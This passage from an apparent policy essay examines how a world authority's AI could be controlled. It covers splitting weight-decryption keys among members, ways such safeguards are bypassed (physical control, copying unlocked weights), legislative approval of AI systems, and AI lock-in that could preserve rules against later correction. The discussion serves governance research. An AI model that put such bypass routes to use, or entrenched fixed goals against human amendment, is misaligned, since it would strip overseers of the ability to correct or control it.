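which is 400 times higher. Members should therefore keep their auditors from seeing one another's work and use models from different developers. Few members could build a leading model of their own, however, so most would have to rely on American or Chinese ones. The authority could also give every auditor the same false records.

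### Keys held by several members

Under split technical control, the authority could not run its AI unless enough members agreed. The members could encrypt the model's weights and divide the key using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. To let any two members unlock the model, the key is set as the height at which a secret straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each member receives a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two members can then draw the line through their points and find the key. A member with only one point learns nothing about the key, because lines through that point can cross the axis at any height.

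A curve with more bends requires more members to agree. If *k* of *n* members must agree, any *k* can act and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block action. With five members and a threshold of three, any three governments could misuse the system and any three could block it. If all five had to agree, a member government with a hidden laboratory could block every search by itself.

The internet has used a similar arrangement since 2010. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, keeps the master key that protects the address system at two secure sites in the United States. At least three of the seven volunteers assigned to a site normally have to bring their keys before staff can use it. In February 2020 a lock jammed and technicians drilled open a safe. That April, because of the pandemic, some volunteers sent their keys to ICANN's staff so the work could go ahead without them. Both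 decisions were sensible, but they show that whoever controls the building can bypass some of the safeguards, and that an emergency can give volunteers a good reason to hand over their keys.

A divided key also protects a model only until someone unlocks it, because anyone who then copies the weights no longer needs the other members. To prevent this, the chips would have to keep the weights sealed and check for the members' consent each time the model ran. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that flexible hardware controls of this kind might take several years to develop. Until then, members could divide the authority's chips among, say, five countries. Each host could cut the power to its share, much as Daniel Deudney's concurrent authorities could block a nuclear launch. But the authority could still use the chips in the other countries if their hosts allowed it, and might train a new model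 without the controls.

### Consent from legislatures

The Institute for Law & AI proposes that the US Congress approve major government AI systems much as the Senate approves senior officials. Congress would ban AI by default from sensitive work such as criminal investigation, domestic intelligence and the use of troops at home. To use a system for that work, the president would submit its design, test results and safeguards to Congress, which would have to pass a law allowing it. One system might do the work of a whole department, so its design could matter as much as the choice of the person in charge. Legislators could also judge a system's general character, which no statute can define in advance.

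A world assembly could vote on the inspectorate's AI in the same way. It would have to approve an exact version, since a little training can change a model's behaviour a lot. Developers replace their models every few months, so the assembly would have to vote that often or let the authority make changes that nobody had examined. The American proposal also exempts testing, and a government could call a system already in use a test. The proposal relies on legislators willing to refuse, and the Institute concedes that Congress is gridlocked and would need a new office of AI experts.

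American war powers law shows how an executive can avoid a vote. A president must end hostilities after about sixty days unless Congress authorises them, but the Obama administration argued in 2011 that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities". A 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress about combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Patell and Guest point out that an AI-run first strike might involve no soldiers and end within a week.

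### Promises by a leading power

Rivals that feared a decisive American lead in AI might attack first, so Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince them that it would not use the lead to destroy their independence. A promise may not convince them, because it is easy to make and the leaders who made it may lose office or change their minds once they can win.

Suppose the leading power would gain *V* by attacking and would lose *m* for breaking its promise. It keeps the promise only if *m* is at least *V*. Damage to its reputation is unlikely to be enough, because a country that dominates the world has less need of a good reputation. Spending money in advance to demonstrate good faith does not help either, because the country loses that money whether or not it attacks and would still gain *V* by attacking.

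It could put something valuable under another country's control, to be lost if it attacks. Patell and Guest suggest AI chips, which the United States could keep abroad and use remotely. But if it had a probability *q* of recovering the chips by force, its expected loss would be only (1 − *q*)*m*, and the chips would have to be worth at least

*V* / (1 − *q*).

With a 90 percent chance of recovering them, that is ten times *V*. The country might also build weapons that fire only after an attack, though it could try to set them off by faking one. A weapon that switches off outside a permitted area would be harder to fool, because it only has to detect its own location.

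Patell and Guest think these measures would probably not reassure a rival that was certain the United States would win and be hostile. Real governments are much less certain, so a modest reduction in fear might prevent a war. The most binding measures are also the most speculative, and no country has tried them with advanced AI.

### When enforcement works too well

Reliable enforcement would also preserve a charter's mistakes. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth forty shillings from a house carried the death penalty. Juries that thought this too harsh often spared the defendant by valuing the goods at thirty-nine shillings, which an AI enforcing the same law would not have done.

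O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules, and conclude that AI agents should probably not obey every law perfectly. Developers would then have to decide how strictly the agents should obey, and whether they should follow a law's wording or its purpose. Those decisions would apply everywhere at once, unlike jury verdicts, which can differ from one jury to another.

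At world scale the mistakes could last far longer. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI would let an institution pursue fixed goals for millions of years. The institution could store copies of its original AI in many places and compare them to correct errors. If people later disagreed about a rule's meaning, the institution could restart the original AI and ask it. An institution with enough force to defeat every rival would have little reason to change.

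The stored original matters to the argument because errors could build up without it. If each year's AI trained its successor and had a 98 percent chance of passing on a rule intact, the rule would have only a 13 percent chance of surviving a century (0.98^100). Checking each successor against the original could catch the errors early. An unamendable clause lasts today only while people accept it, but with these checks it could stay in force after everyone who wanted it was gone.

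Finnveden and colleagues describe what the technology could allow if AI reliably did what its designers intended. Patell and Guest doubt that anyone can yet make a rule persist through many generations of AI. They add that doing so would suppress people's ability to correct an AI's goals, which many safety plans rely on, and that the same method could preserve malicious principles. The evidence on alignment training supports their doubt for now, which means that limits on a world authority would also be unreliable if they were built into AI. Training good enough to make those limits hold would also preserve any mistakes in them.

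The danger is smaller if the AI may only refuse to act. If the inspectorate's AI will not help to arrest anyone and the members later decide that inspectors need that power, human police could still make the arrests. The members would have no such alternative if the AI used force to stop them from changing the charter.

### Charters that fix only the procedure

Founders could avoid making particular policies permanent by protecting only the procedure for changing them. New Zealand comes close to this. Its parliament can change most laws by a simple majority, but changing a few election rules, including the voting age and the length of a parliamentary term, requires the support of three-quarters of its members or a referendum. In 2022 parliament voted to require a 60 percent majority for privatising public water services, but it removed the clause within weeks after constitutional lawyers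 objected to giving an ordinary policy such protection.

An authority's AI could apply the same distinction, depending on which version of the charter its designers told it to follow.

| The AI follows | A mistaken limit | The easiest way to abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| The charter as first adopted | Stays until people replace the AI | Write a bad charter at the start |
| The charter as lawfully amended | Members can remove it | Control the amending vote |
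| The amended charter, until a fixed date | Members can remove it or let it lapse | Control the amending vote, or block renewal to win concessions |

Following the amended charter is better than following the original, but the voting rules can be mistaken, and the countries that benefit from them could refuse to change them. An AI that only counted votes would have accepted the two-thirds majority that Hitler's government got by intimidation in 1933. If the AI could reject a vote because of intimidation, it would become the final judge of whether the members had governed themselves properly.

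O'Keefe and colleagues mention a suggestion that military AI systems could stay inactive during a constitutional crisis and leave it to human forces. That would keep the systems from enforcing either a coup or an obsolete rule. This approach would work only if the authority still had enough soldiers and officials to function without AI.
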